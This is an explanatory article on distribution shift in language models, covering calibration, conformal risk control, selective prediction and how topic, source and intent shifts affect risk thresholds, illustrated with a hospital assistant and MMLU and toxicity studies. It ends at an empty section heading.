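# Distribution shift in language models: how prompt topic, source domain and user intent change risk

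## Risk scores, thresholds and calibration data

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to test a system and the data it receives in use. For a language model, the data are prompts and any documents attached to them. Prompts vary in topic, in the source of their documents and in what the user wants. An error rate measured on one collection of prompts describes only that collection, but operators apply it to others because labeling costs money and future prompts are not yet available.

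A hospital might use one assistant to answer questions from staff and patients, summarise clinical notes, and screen out harmful requests before they reach the model. "Risk" means something different in each job. In question answering, it is a wrong answer. In a summary, it is an unsupported statement, such as a dose that appears nowhere in the notes. In screening, it is that the filter may let through a request for help in poisoning somebody or block a nurse's harmless question about overdoses.

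A risk score puts any of these on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is worse. *PromptShift-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026), a study of thresholds for language models whose prompts change, uses three such scores: 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, one minus the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, and the probability of toxicity that a separate classifier assigns to a text. For a summary, the natural score is the share of its statements that the notes do not support. *Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2024) mentions ROUGE, which is easier to compute but measures how closely a summary resembles a reference text, and a summary that gives the wrong dose can still resemble the reference closely.

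Zollo and colleagues also distinguish the loss on one output from the risk over a population of outputs. The mean is the simplest population measure, but an operator who worries about the worst replies may prefer another. Their example is an organisation that wants to be 95 per cent sure that at least 92.5 per cent of its chatbot's replies score below 0.05 for toxicity, which a low mean would not show. Below, "risk score" always means the score of a single output.

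An actual risk score requires someone to check and label the output. When the system has to decide, it has only a predicted risk score, usually from the model's own confidence or a classifier. A threshold is the cut-off on a score that determines whether the system answers, abstains, blocks or asks for review. Calibration data are the labelled examples the operator uses to set the threshold, or to adjust the model's confidence, before the system is used.

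### Two meanings of calibration

"Calibration" covers both of those activities, which have different aims. A model's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. For example, 80 per cent of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence should be correct. Expected calibration error measures how far a model is from this. To compute it, analysts usually sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the absolute difference between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin, and average these differences, weighting each bin by its share of the answers.

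Suppose 100 answers are split into two bins. The upper bin holds 60 answers with an average confidence of 0.90, and 45 of them are right, which is a share of 0.75 and a gap of 0.15. The lower bin holds 40 answers with an average confidence of 0.40, and 18 of them are right, which is a share of 0.45 and a gap of 0.05. The expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

Binning can hide large calibration errors. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, a textbook by Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), gives an example in which every confidence lies in a narrow range around 0.5. Applied to a model that answers questions, the example makes answers in the middle half of that range always right and those in the outer quarters always wrong. If two bins meet at 0.5, each contains as many right answers as wrong ones and has an average confidence close to 0.5, so the binned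 error is almost zero. The unbinned error, which compares each confidence value with the frequency of right answers at exactly that value, is 0.5. However, labelled data can bound the binned error for any model. By the textbook's formula, with 1,000 labelled answers, the true binned error exceeds the estimate by more than 0.08 at most 5% of the time. No comparable bound exists for the unbinned error when confidence varies continuously.

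Language models are often poorly calibrated. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) tested six open-weight models on tasks such as extracting names from text, filling in structured records and answering factual questions. Average confidence ranged from 74 to 97 per cent, while actual average risk ranged from 3 per cent on the structured records to 80 per cent on one set of factual questions. Expected calibration error ranged from 0.05 to 0.61.

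To calibrate a threshold, the operator chooses a target level, alpha, which is the share of violations or errors they will accept, and looks for a cut-off that meets it. This works even if the model's confidence does not match how often it is right. If a model reports 95 per cent confidence on answers that are right only 60 per cent of the time, the operator can see this from labelled examples and set the cut-off accordingly.

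### Split conformal prediction

The standard way to set such a cut-off comes from conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began to develop in the late 1990s. The "split" version keeps the data that trained the model apart from the calibration data. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, set it out in four steps. For questions with a fixed list of possible answers, they look like this:

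1. Take a trained model and leave it alone from now on.
2. Choose a score. Here it is one minus the probability that the model gives to an option, so the actual risk score of a labelled question is one minus the probability of its correct option.
3. Compute the actual risk scores of *n* fresh labelled questions and sort them from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score at position (*n* + 1)(1 − alpha), rounded up.
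4. For a new question, keep every option whose score is at or below the threshold.

With 99 calibration scores and alpha = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th smallest score, because (99 + 1) × (1 − 0.1) = 90. If that score is 0.85, the system keeps every option that the model gives a probability of at least 0.15. The operator might let the assistant answer when one option remains and send the question to a person when several do.

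The method guarantees that the correct option is kept with probability at least 1 − alpha, which is 90 per cent here. Equivalently, the new question's actual risk score exceeds the threshold at most 10 per cent of the time. The violation rate is the share of cases in which this happens, and coverage is one minus the violation rate. If no two scores tie, coverage is also at most 1 − alpha + 1/(*n* + 1), or 91 per cent, so the threshold is only slightly higher than it needs to be.

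The proof works by ranking the new question's score together with the 99 old ones. If the new score is equally likely to hold any of the 100 ranks, it has a 90 in 100 chance of being among the lowest 90, and in that case it cannot exceed the 90th smallest of the old scores. To make every rank equally likely, the method requires the calibration examples and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one population satisfy this, as do random draws without replacement from a finite pool. If the hospital shuffles last year's log of questions and labels the first 99, the hundredth is exchangeable with them. Next year's questions may not be, and the guarantee can then fail.

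The assumption also fails if the model was trained on the calibration questions. Its risk scores tend to be lower on questions it has seen than on new ones, so the threshold will be too low.

The argument is attractive because it assumes nothing about the quality of the model, but a valid threshold can still be useless. Opoku and Banahene ran a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on 2,565 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many school and professional subjects. It answered 60.5 per cent of them correctly. When it was wrong, it was often very wrong, and the risk score at the 90 per cent mark was above 0.95 in every broad subject area. A threshold that high excludes almost nothing. Their decision rule intervenes, rather than letting the model answer, whenever the threshold is above 0.5, and it did so at least 99.9 per cent of the time. A very small calibration set also makes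 the threshold useless. With eight scores or fewer and alpha = 0.1, the required position is beyond the end of the list, so the system has to keep every option.

The 90 per cent is also an average over cases. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a population with 90 per cent of people in group A and 10 per cent in group B. A method that always covers the true answer for group A and never for group B has 90 per cent coverage. If group B were the patients who write in a second language, the hospital would meet its target even though the method never covered the true answer for those patients.

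The 90 per cent coverage is also an average over calibration sets. An operator draws only one set, and the long-run coverage of the resulting threshold may be above or below 90 per cent. With 1,000 calibration examples, it typically lies between 88 and 92 per cent. With 99 examples, the range is roughly 84 to 96 per cent, which is wide for a hospital that has promised 90 per cent.

### Conformal risk control

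*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends the method from yes-or-no violations to losses that vary by degree, such as how unfaithful a summary is. It works for any loss that has an upper limit, B, and never rises as the threshold becomes more cautious.

Suppose the assistant drafts a summary, predicts a risk score for each statement, and deletes statements that score above a cut-off. The loss is the number of unsupported statements that remain, divided by the total number of statements in the draft. Lowering the cut-off cannot increase this loss, because it only removes more statements. If we divided by the number of remaining statements instead, deleting a supported statement could increase the loss.

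The operator picks the least cautious threshold at which

(sum of the *n* calibration losses + B) / (*n* + 1) ≤ alpha.

With 99 examples, B = 1 and alpha = 0.1, the calibration losses may total at most 9. If the loss is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, at most nine of the 99 scores may lie above the threshold. The rule then again sets the threshold at the 90th smallest score, so split conformal prediction is a special case of this rule.

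If the operator could also observe the new case's loss, they could choose the least cautious threshold at which all 100 losses averaged at most alpha. Because the cases are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to be any of the 100, so its expected loss at that threshold would be at most alpha. The operator cannot observe that loss, so they use the worst possible value, B, instead. This can only make the threshold more cautious, which never raises the loss, so the expected loss is still at most alpha.

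In practice, the method comes close to its target. In one of the paper's tests, the task was to mark polyps in images of the gut while missing no more than 10 per cent of the polyp pixels on average. With 1,000 calibration images, the average miss rate over 1,000 random splits of the data was 9.87 per cent.

Such a guarantee can limit the share of harmful requests that get through the hospital's filter, because that share falls as the filter becomes more cautious. It doesn't limit the share of harmless requests that the filter blocks, which rises with caution, so even a filter that blocks everything would satisfy it. To know how often the filter blocks harmless requests like the nurse's question, the hospital has to measure that rate separately.

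### Selective prediction

Often the hospital wants the assistant to answer when it is confident and abstain otherwise, with no more than one in ten of its answers wrong. This is called selective prediction. The error rate is the share of answered prompts that the assistant gets wrong, and the answer rate is the share of all prompts that it answers.

Here, "coverage" always means one minus the violation rate, as it does in papers on conformal prediction. Ninety per cent coverage therefore means that nine in ten risk scores stayed within the threshold. Work on selective prediction commonly uses the same word for the answer rate, so ninety per cent coverage there would mean that the system answered nine in ten questions.

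An average guarantee over all prompts does not carry over to the answered ones, because errors may be more common among the prompts selected for answering than elsewhere. Conformal risk control does not apply directly either, because raising the confidence cut-off can raise the error rate among the remaining answers. If only the most confident of five answers is wrong, the error rate is one in five. Raising the cut-off to drop the two least confident answers increases it to one in three, and raising it until only the most confident answer remains increases it to 100%. For losses that can increase in this way, the 2022 conformal risk control rule may miss its target by almost any amount.

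Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, shows what survives. The paper first rewrites the goal as an ordinary average. Charge 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong answer and alpha for an abstention; the average charge is at most alpha exactly when the error rate among answered questions is. Raising the cut-off past a wrong answer lowers its charge from 1 to alpha, but raising it past a right answer lifts the charge from 0 to alpha, which is why the loss can go either way. The guarantee then depends on stability. Let K be the largest number of places in the confidence ranking by which the chosen cut-off moves when one example is left out. The error rate among answered questions is at most

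alpha + 2 × max(alpha, 1 − alpha) × (average K) / (*n* + 1).

With 999 calibration examples, alpha = 0.1 and an average K of five, the extra term is 0.009, so the hospital could promise a limit of 10.9 per cent. Angelopoulos expects K to be small when the model's confidence is reasonably good at ranking right answers above wrong ones, and proposes estimating K by resampling the calibration data.

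Kotte wants a stronger guarantee that holds for the particular threshold the operator ends up with, except for a 10 per cent chance of an unlucky calibration set. The procedure starts at the strictest cut-off and works downwards. At each step it adds a safety margin to the observed error rate among answered examples, and it stops at the first cut-off where the total exceeds alpha. Because of this margin, the simplest version with alpha = 0.1 needs about 150 answered calibration examples to certify a cut-off, even if every answer is right. Across 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and strict target level, this version certified a threshold in 51, and the best of three versions did so in 80.

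Better statistics would not have helped in most of the remaining cases, because the models were wrong too often. Suppose the error rate over all questions is *m*, and the system answers a share *p* of them with an error rate no higher than the target, alpha. Then *m* is at most alpha × *p* + (1 − *p*), a limit reached only if the system would have got every skipped question wrong. The system must therefore abstain on at least (*m* − alpha)/(1 − alpha) of all questions, however good its confidence scores are. For the factual questions on which the models were wrong 80 per cent of the time, a 10 per cent target means leaving at least 78 per cent unanswered.

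## Three statistical kinds of shift

Next year's prompts at the hospital may not be exchangeable with the calibration examples if staff ask about different things (covariate shift), if harmful requests become more common (label shift), or if the right answer to a familiar question changes (concept shift).

Write x for an input, meaning a prompt with any attached document, and y for its label. In question answering, y is the right answer. In screening, it is whether the request is harmful. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of each combination of input and label, and it factors in two ways:

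P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x) = P(y) P(x|y).

P(x) is the mix of inputs, and P(y|x) is the probability of each label for a given input. P(y) is the share of each class, and P(x|y) is the mix of inputs within a class.

In covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y|x) stays the same. The hospital receives more questions about rare drugs, but each question is as hard as before. If the model does not change, its average risk on any given input also stays the same.

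In label shift, P(y) changes and P(x|y) stays the same. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* illustrates this with diseases that cause symptoms. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 messages to the hospital come from patients with an infection, and that 160 of those mention fever, as do 40 of the other 800. Of the 800 messages that don't mention fever, 40 come from infected patients, so the chance of infection is 5 per cent. Suppose an epidemic then raises the number of messages from infected patients to 600 in every 1,000. If both groups describe themselves as before, 480 infected and 20 uninfected patients mention fever. Of the 500 messages that don't mention it, 120 come from infected patients, so the chance of infection rises to 24 per cent.

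So label shift usually also changes P(y|x), which makes it easy to confuse with concept shift. In concept shift, the same input has a different risk or a different right answer for reasons other than a change in class shares. For example, when the hospital adopts a new dosing guideline, last year's right answer becomes wrong.

Researchers use these terms inconsistently. Shimodaira (2000) introduced the term "covariate shift" in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, for situations such as sample surveys, where the people observed differ from the whole population. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) tried to standardise the vocabulary in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*. They found one paper, co-written by one of them, that defined covariate shift as a change in P(y|x), the opposite of the usual meaning.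 Their closing summary misprints the condition for label shift, which they call "prior probability shift".

They also reserve "concept shift" for cases where the other factor, such as the mix of inputs, stays the same. The definition above omits that condition because the mix and the risks can change together. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) omits it too, but associates concept shift with new classes, such as a fox shown to a classifier trained only on cats and dogs.

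### Splitting a rise in errors

Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought that shifts in both factors at once were rarer than shifts in only one, and too hard to solve. Later authors treat them as normal. *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Calibration of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) reports that covariate and concept shift almost always occur together in image data, because noise that alters a picture also makes its class more ambiguous. An operator who sees errors rise therefore needs to know how much each shift contributed.

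Suppose the assistant fails on 5 per cent of easy prompts and 25 per cent of hard ones. In the calibration setting, 80 per cent of prompts are easy. In the deployment setting, only 40 per cent are, and the assistant now fails on 35 per cent of the hard ones. The error rates are:

- old mix, old risks: 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 25 = 9 per cent
- new mix, old risks: 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 25 = 17 per cent
- new mix, new risks: 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 35 = 23 per cent

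Of the 14-point rise, 8 points come from the changed mix and 6 from the changed risks. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) use this split, first changing the mix while holding the risks at their old values, and then changing the risks.

The split depends on which change we make first. If we change the risks first, the error rate goes from 9 to 11 per cent, so the changed risk accounts for only 2 points and the mix for 12. The 4-point difference between the two orders is the added share of hard prompts times the increase in their failure rate (0.4 × 10), so it arises only when both change.

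In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) instead compare old and new risks on a shared mix, which gives the most weight to inputs that are common in both settings. An input's weight is proportional to pq/(p + q), where p and q are its shares in the two settings. In this example, the shared mix is 64 per cent easy and 36 per cent hard, so the 10-point increase on hard prompts contributes 3.6 points.

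| Method | Points from the mix | Points from changed risk |
|---|---|---|
| Change the mix first | 8 | 6 |
| Change the risks first | 12 | 2 |
| Shared mix (Cai and colleagues) | 10.4 | 3.6 |

None of these splits is uniquely correct, so a report that attributes "6 points to concept shift" should name its method. A split still helps an operator choose a remedy. Cai and colleagues consider a model that predicts whether people have jobs, with an accuracy of 70 per cent in West Virginia and 61 per cent in Maryland. If accuracy is lower in Maryland only because it has more of the kinds of people the model predicts less accurately, the West Virginia data remain useful, and analysts can reweight them to resemble Maryland. If similar people are not equally likely to have jobs in the two states, the analysts may need new labels from Maryland or additional variables.

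The overall error rate can also stay the same while both factors change. If 95 per cent of prompts were now easy, and the assistant failed on 5 per cent of those and 85 per cent of the hard ones, the error rate would still be 9 per cent (0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 85). Singh and colleagues therefore test for large changes within subgroups instead of relying on the average.

### What unlabelled prompts cannot reveal

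All of these calculations use labels from the deployment setting. A hospital normally has thousands of new prompts and few labels for them, so it would be convenient to work out the new error rate from the prompts alone. The argument that this is impossible without further assumptions goes as follows:

1. A log of unlabelled prompts contains only values of x. However long it grows, it can establish only the new P(x).
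2. The new error rate depends on the new P(x) and on the new risk of each prompt.
3. The old labelled examples establish the old risk of each prompt. Unless something links the two settings, the new risk could be different.
4. Two deployments can therefore share the same old examples and the same new log but have different error rates, and no method that uses only these data can tell them apart.

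In the example, anyone who can recognise a hard prompt from its text could use the log to find that 60 per cent of prompts are now hard. The overall error rate is 17 per cent if hard prompts still fail 25 per cent of the time and 23 per cent if they now fail 35 per cent of the time. A longer log would give a more precise estimate of the share of hard prompts but would not help determine how often they fail. Labelling the responses to 200 hard prompts as right or wrong would be enough to distinguish the two failure rates, since the standard error would be only about 3 points.

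Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a general version in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. If the classifier could be any classifier, its accuracy in deployment is identifiable exactly when the assumptions, the old labelled distribution and the new P(x) together determine the new P(y|x). *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) makes a similar point with two possible deployments that differ only in how their data are labelled.

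The third premise is the most open to dispute, because operators often have grounds for linking the settings. If they can assume covariate shift, and every kind of new prompt also occurs in the old data, they can apply the old risk for each kind to the new mix of prompts. They can often work out the new class shares from the prompts if they can assume label shift instead. But they have to know which assumption is right, and the prompts may fit both.

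Suppose the hospital's assistant flags a message as a likely infection whenever it mentions fever. In the calibration data above, it is wrong about 80 messages in every 1,000: 40 from uninfected patients with fever and 40 from infected patients without it. Later, half of all messages mention fever. In the epidemic described earlier, the assistant would be wrong about 140 in every 1,000. If there is no epidemic and the hospital has merely started to direct patients with fever to the assistant, only the mix of messages with and without fever changes. The assistant would then be wrong about 20 per cent of the 500 messages with fever and 5 per cent of the 500 without, or 125 in total. The share of infected patients would be 60 per cent in the epidemic and 42.5 per cent otherwise, but the share of messages mentioning fever would be the same in both logs.

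Some methods still estimate accuracy without new labels. Garg and colleagues' method, Average Thresholded Confidence, uses old labelled data to find a confidence cut-off where the share of examples below it equals the error rate. It then estimates the new error rate as the share of new examples below the same cut-off. On a range of image and language benchmarks, its estimates were two to four times more accurate than those of earlier methods, which suggests that confidence often falls when errors rise. But the method uses only the inputs and the model's confidence, so it would give the same estimate for the deployment with 17 per cent errors and the one with 23 per cent. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that it must fail on some shifts.

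An operator could instead be cautious enough for the worst case. In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) study systems that return a set of possible labels and must include the true one at a chosen rate for every class. They construct pairs of deployments that can't be told apart without labels but need different thresholds. Any rule that meets the chosen rate in both has to return larger sets than necessary in one of them, even with unlimited unlabelled data.

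Risk scores that a fixed program computes from the output, such as a toxicity classifier's probability, are an exception. Zollo and colleagues point out that such scores need no reference answer. The operator can therefore score the output for every new prompt without labelling and average the results. What the hospital's staff consider toxic might still change, and the classifier's scores would not reflect that.

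### Recording the missing variable

One objection is that concept shift is just covariate shift with a variable missing. Suppose half of the hard prompts concern doses for adults, where the assistant fails 15 per cent of the time, and half concern doses for children, where it fails 35 per cent of the time. Its failure rate on hard prompts is then 25 per cent. If all hard prompts later concern children, that rate rises to 35 per cent, even though neither kind of question has become riskier. Once the operator records the patient's age group, the change in the mix of prompts explains the entire rise from 9 to 23 per cent.

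In symbols, if u is the missing variable, then

P(y|x) = sum over u of P(u|x) P(y|x, u).

P(y|x) can change because P(u|x) changes, even when P(y|x, u) stays the same. If we treat x and u together as the input, this is covariate shift. Cai and colleagues list unrecorded factors among the causes of changes in P(y|x), and suggest looking for additional variables that make the relationship stable.

The objection is right about cases like this one and is a good reason not to sort prompts too coarsely. However, the operator needs u, here the patient's age, for the old examples as well as the new ones. The operator can extract the age from prompts that state it, but cannot divide last year's labels by age if the prompts say only "the patient" and nobody kept the records.

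User intent is even harder to account for. A system can infer intent from the text, but an inference that uses only the text is a function of x, so adding it to the input provides no new information and leaves P(y|x) as unstable as before. Information from outside the prompt, such as a verified staff login, can help.

An operator can easily record the date as part of the input, since every log has it, but every new input then carries a date that never occurs in the old data. No input occurs in both settings, so the claim that "the same input has the same risk" is trivially true, and the old labels alone cannot establish any of the new risks. The operator has turned concept shift into a form of covariate shift, which they still cannot correct without new labels or a further assumption, such as that risk changes slowly over time.

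Chen and Xia (2026) show in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that concept shift is poorly defined when some inputs occur in only one setting, because the usual measure, an average difference in P(y|x), can then take arbitrary values. This is normal with free text. People seldom type exactly the same long prompt twice, so in practice "the same prompt" means a similar one.

Their alternative makes the similarity explicit by matching old inputs with new ones so that the total distance between matched inputs is small. A penalty term ensures that there is only one best matching. The method then compares the label distributions within each matched pair and averages the differences. The result is well defined even when the settings share no inputs, but it depends on the chosen distance. If "5 mg" and "50 mg" are nearly identical under that distance, the method will pair questions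 with different right answers and count the difference as concept shift, although no answer has changed.

### How topic, source domain and user intent fit in

Prompt topic, source domain and user intent describe what changed in the world, while the statistical kinds describe which part of P(x, y) changed as a result. Moreno-Torres and colleagues similarly separate kinds of shift from their causes, one of which is how people select examples. The hospital's reviewers introduce no shift if they label a random sample of prompts, but they may introduce covariate shift if they label only prompts in English. If they include more harmful requests, chosen at random from all the harmful ones, they introduce label shift. If their choice depends on both the text and the label, any kind of shift can result.

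In the same way, a change in topic, source domain or intent can produce any of the three:

| What changed | Covariate shift | Label shift | Concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt topic | Staff ask more about rare drugs, and each question is as hard as before. | The system sorts messages by topic, and more of them are about the heart. | Patients ask "How long should I stay at home?" about flu instead of measles, without naming the illness. |
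| Source domain | Long discharge letters replace short ones. | A checker looks for unsupported statements in summaries, and summaries of a new ward's notes contain more of the usual ones. | "MS" means multiple sclerosis in one ward's notes and mitral stenosis in another's. |
| User intent | More users write that they are revising for an exam. | More people seek help with poisoning, in the usual wording. | People planning a poisoning start to word their requests as nurses do. |

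Some of these entries depend on the task. For example, an increase in messages about the heart is a covariate shift for an assistant that answers them but a label shift for a system that sorts them by topic.

A medical question and a medical record to summarise share a topic, but the actual risk score measures wrong answers for the question and unsupported statements for the summary. Because y has a different meaning in each case, none of the three definitions applies directly. The hospital could create a common score, such as whether a pharmacist would object to the output. Moving from questions to summaries would then formally count as covariate shift, but a calibration set of short questions contains no records, so it provides no earlier risk measurements for records that the hospital could reuse.

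The same question about the largest safe dose of a painkiller could come from a nurse or from someone planning to poison a relative. The correct dose is the same for both, so nothing has shifted if the risk score measures wrong answers, but if it measures harm, the risk depends on who is asking. If more poisoners send requests and their usual wording stays the same, the hospital faces label shift. If they start copying the nurses' wording, P(x|y) changes for harmful requests, and the hospital faces concept shift. In either case, a filter that sees only the text cannot tell a nurse from a poisoner who sends the same question, but the hospital can still measure how often such requests turn out to be harmful.

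The right answer to a question such as "Which flu vaccine is recommended this winter?" can change every year. This is concept shift without any change in the prompts. A model that nobody updates will give the same answer with the same confidence, so neither the prompts nor the confidence scores will show that the answer is now wrong. If the hospital updates the model but keeps the old answer key, staff will mark correct answers as errors, and the measured error rate can rise while the real one falls.

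## Changes in prompt topic: question answering

Here, a topic shift means that the subject of the questions changes while the task, format, model and definition of a right answer stay the same. The hospital might calibrate its assistant on multiple-choice questions about heart drugs and then use it for multiple-choice questions about infections. Benchmarks that use one format for every subject come close to this, but their questions often differ in other ways too. A law question may include a long case description, and a mathematics question may need several steps of calculation, so a difference in risk between the two may not come from the subject itself.

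Split conformal prediction sets the threshold at about the 1 − alpha quantile of the risk scores. With alpha = 0.1, this is about the 0.9 quantile, the score that 90 per cent of cases stay at or below. A new topic therefore makes the threshold inaccurate only if it changes the scores around that quantile. A change limited to scores around the median, or 0.5 quantile, does not affect it.

### Typical risk and tail risk

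In their MMLU experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Opoku and Banahene used 45 questions from each of 57 subjects and grouped the subjects into four broad categories. The median risk score, again one minus the probability of the correct option, ranged from 0.097 in the easiest category to 0.551 in the hardest, so the model typically gave the correct option a probability of about 90 per cent in the easiest category and 45 per cent in the hardest. The 0.9 quantile varied much less across categories, from 0.955 to 0.980.

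A threshold set on questions from one category worked about as well on the others. Opoku and Banahene built 24 streams of questions, one for each order of the four categories. In each stream, they set a threshold on the first 256 questions, which all came from one category, and kept it for the rest. Average coverage was 90.0 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points between streams. In 20 shuffled streams, which have no topic shift, the average was 90.1 per cent and the standard deviation was 1.7 points. Most of the variation between the category streams was therefore due to chance in the calibration sample.

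Toxicity gave a different result. In a second experiment, the older model GPT-2 continued 4,000 prompts, and a classifier estimated the probability that each continuation was toxic. Opoku and Banahene sorted the prompts into four equal bands by the prompts' own toxicity. The 0.9 quantile of the continuations' risk was 0.004 in the mildest band and 0.583 in the most toxic. A second model and classifier gave a similar spread, from 0.004 to 0.446. The bands show how coverage changes when the upper tail of risk shifts, although they are not topics in the ordinary sense. A threshold set from the start of the stream gave average coverage of 86.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 8.1 points. When the prompts ran from mildest to most toxic, coverage was 69.5 per cent. In the reverse order it was 99.7 per cent, because the threshold was 0.979 and hardly any continuation could exceed it.

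The distance that the relevant quantile moves also depends on the target level:

| Target level (alpha) | Quantile | Range across MMLU categories | Range across toxicity bands (GPT-2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | not reported | 0.858 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.025 | 0.579 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.077 | 0.094 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.242 | not reported |

As alpha increases, the range grows on MMLU but shrinks for toxicity. A likely reason is that the scores form two clusters, one near 0 and one at high values. A quantile varies little between topics if it lies well inside the same cluster for all of them, but varies widely if it lies in the low cluster for some topics and the high cluster for others.

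Qwen answered about 40 per cent of the MMLU questions wrongly, so the worst tenth of answers in every category were confident errors. At alpha = 0.3, the threshold is closer to the border between wrong and right answers, and the categories begin to differ. In the toxicity experiment, only 4.1 per cent of continuations scored above 0.5, and most of those followed prompts in the most toxic band. They made up more than a tenth but less than a fifth of that band's continuations, so its threshold is among the high scores at alpha = 0.1 (the 0.9 quantile) and among the low scores at alpha = 0.2.

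### Why accuracy by topic is not enough

An operator who has no risk quantiles may look at accuracy by topic instead. Accuracy counts the wrong answers but ignores how wrong they are. Suppose the hospital has 100 labelled questions on each of three topics:

| Topic | Right answers | Wrong answers | Accuracy | 0.9 quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | 80, each with risk 0.05 | 20, each with risk 0.60 | 80 per cent | 0.60 |
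| Doses | 80, each with risk 0.05 | 20, each with risk 0.95 | 80 per cent | 0.95 |
| Rare drugs | 50, each with risk 0.05 | 50, each with risk 0.95 | 50 per cent | 0.95 |

If the hospital sets its threshold at 0.60 using questions about side effects and then receives questions about doses, 20 per cent of the scores exceed the threshold. That is twice the target, although accuracy has not changed. If it sets the threshold at 0.95 using questions about doses and then receives questions about rare drugs, no score exceeds it, although accuracy has fallen by 30 points.

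If a threshold set on one topic is lower than the one a new topic needs, the rate of extra violations equals the share of the new topic's scores that lie between the two thresholds. The distance between the thresholds isn't enough to predict this rate, because a gap of 0.025 may contain hardly any scores or a great many. For Qwen on MMLU, the coverage figures show that it contained few.

Accuracy still matters. If the assistant answers every question, patients face the topic's error rate rather than its violation rate. Qwen's threshold was stable but still too high to be useful.

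### Coverage when one subject stands in for another

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, got a less reassuring result on the same benchmark. They used 10,000 MMLU questions from 17 subjects, with six answer options per question instead of the usual four. They set a threshold on one subject and tested it on another, for all 272 ordered pairs of subjects. They did this with 16 open models from nine families, including Llama-2, Falcon, Mistral, Qwen and Yi. The risk score was again one minus the probability of the correct option, and alpha was 0.1.

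Every model had pairs of subjects for which coverage fell well below 90 per cent. For several models, the median coverage over the 272 pairs was also below 90 per cent, and Lin and colleagues conclude from this that standard conformal prediction under-covers in more than half of the pairs.

That conclusion is too strong, because their design limits how many pairs can under-cover. Suppose law needs a threshold of 0.90 and medicine one of 0.95:

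1. A threshold set on law is lower than medicine needs, so it under-covers medicine.
2. A threshold set on medicine is higher than law needs, so it covers at least 90 per cent of law.
3. The same holds for any two subjects, because each subject's full set of questions serves both for calibration and for testing. At least one direction of every pair reaches 90 per cent.
4. Apart from rounding, then, no more than 136 of the 272 pairs can fall short, however severe the shift.

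Median coverage will therefore usually be close to 90 per cent whether the subjects differ slightly or greatly. The average is more informative because coverage can fall up to 90 points below the target but rise only 10 above it. In Opoku and Banahene's streams, for example, average coverage stayed at 90 per cent across MMLU categories but fell to 86.7 per cent across toxicity bands.

The pairs with the lowest coverage are the better evidence of a topic effect, but some of their spread is due to chance. Subjects in this dataset average about 590 questions. If two samples of that size came from the same subject, the coverage of one under the other's threshold would have a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. Coverage of 87 or 93 per cent would therefore be unremarkable, but 80 per cent would be very unlikely unless the subjects really differed. Chance variation also appears in *Conformal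 P-Value in Multiple-Choice Question Answering Tasks with Provable Risk Control* (2025), which split MMLU and a harder version, MMLU-Pro, into equal calibration and test halves 100 times. Average error rates stayed below the target levels, but the rates varied much more from split to split in some subjects than in others.

### Reconciling the two MMLU studies

Opoku and Banahene average over streams that each run through all four categories, so too many violations in one category can offset too few in another. Lin and colleagues instead show each pair of subjects separately, so the failures remain visible.

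A broad category mixes at least a dozen of MMLU's 57 subjects, which hides differences between them. Opoku and Banahene saw some of these differences in 20 further streams, in which the 57 subjects arrived one after another in random order, so the first 256 questions covered about six subjects. Average coverage was 90.5 per cent, so the threshold still held overall. But in the worst run of 120 consecutive questions, the violation rate averaged 24.6 per cent, compared with 18.0 per cent in the shuffled streams and 18.3 per cent in the category streams.

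The model matters too. Qwen's highest risk scores were close to 1 in every category. A model that spreads its probability over six options may have many scores bunched near its threshold, so a small difference in the threshold would change coverage a lot. A pairwise comparison of subjects using Qwen's recorded scores would be an easy test of this conjecture.

The results are compatible because a threshold can hold on average over a broad mix of questions and still fail on a particular subject. If the hospital calibrates on one department's questions and then opens the assistant to another department, the pairwise result is more relevant. The average is more relevant if both the old and new questions cover many subjects.

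Calibrating on all subjects together doesn't remove the problem. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) tested two open models, Mistral 7B and Llama3 8B, on multiple-choice questions in 16 categories, with coverage targets between 50 and 80 per cent. In a comparison of two categories, a single threshold met the target overall but missed it within each category. This happened without any distribution shift. Once the mix of topics changes, such a threshold will miss the target overall too. Suppose coverage is 95 per cent on heart questions and 85 per cent on infection questions. With equal numbers of each, overall coverage is 90 per cent. If infection questions grow to 80 per cent of the total, overall coverage falls to 87 per cent, even though coverage on each topic hasn't changed.

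### Errors by subject in more recent models

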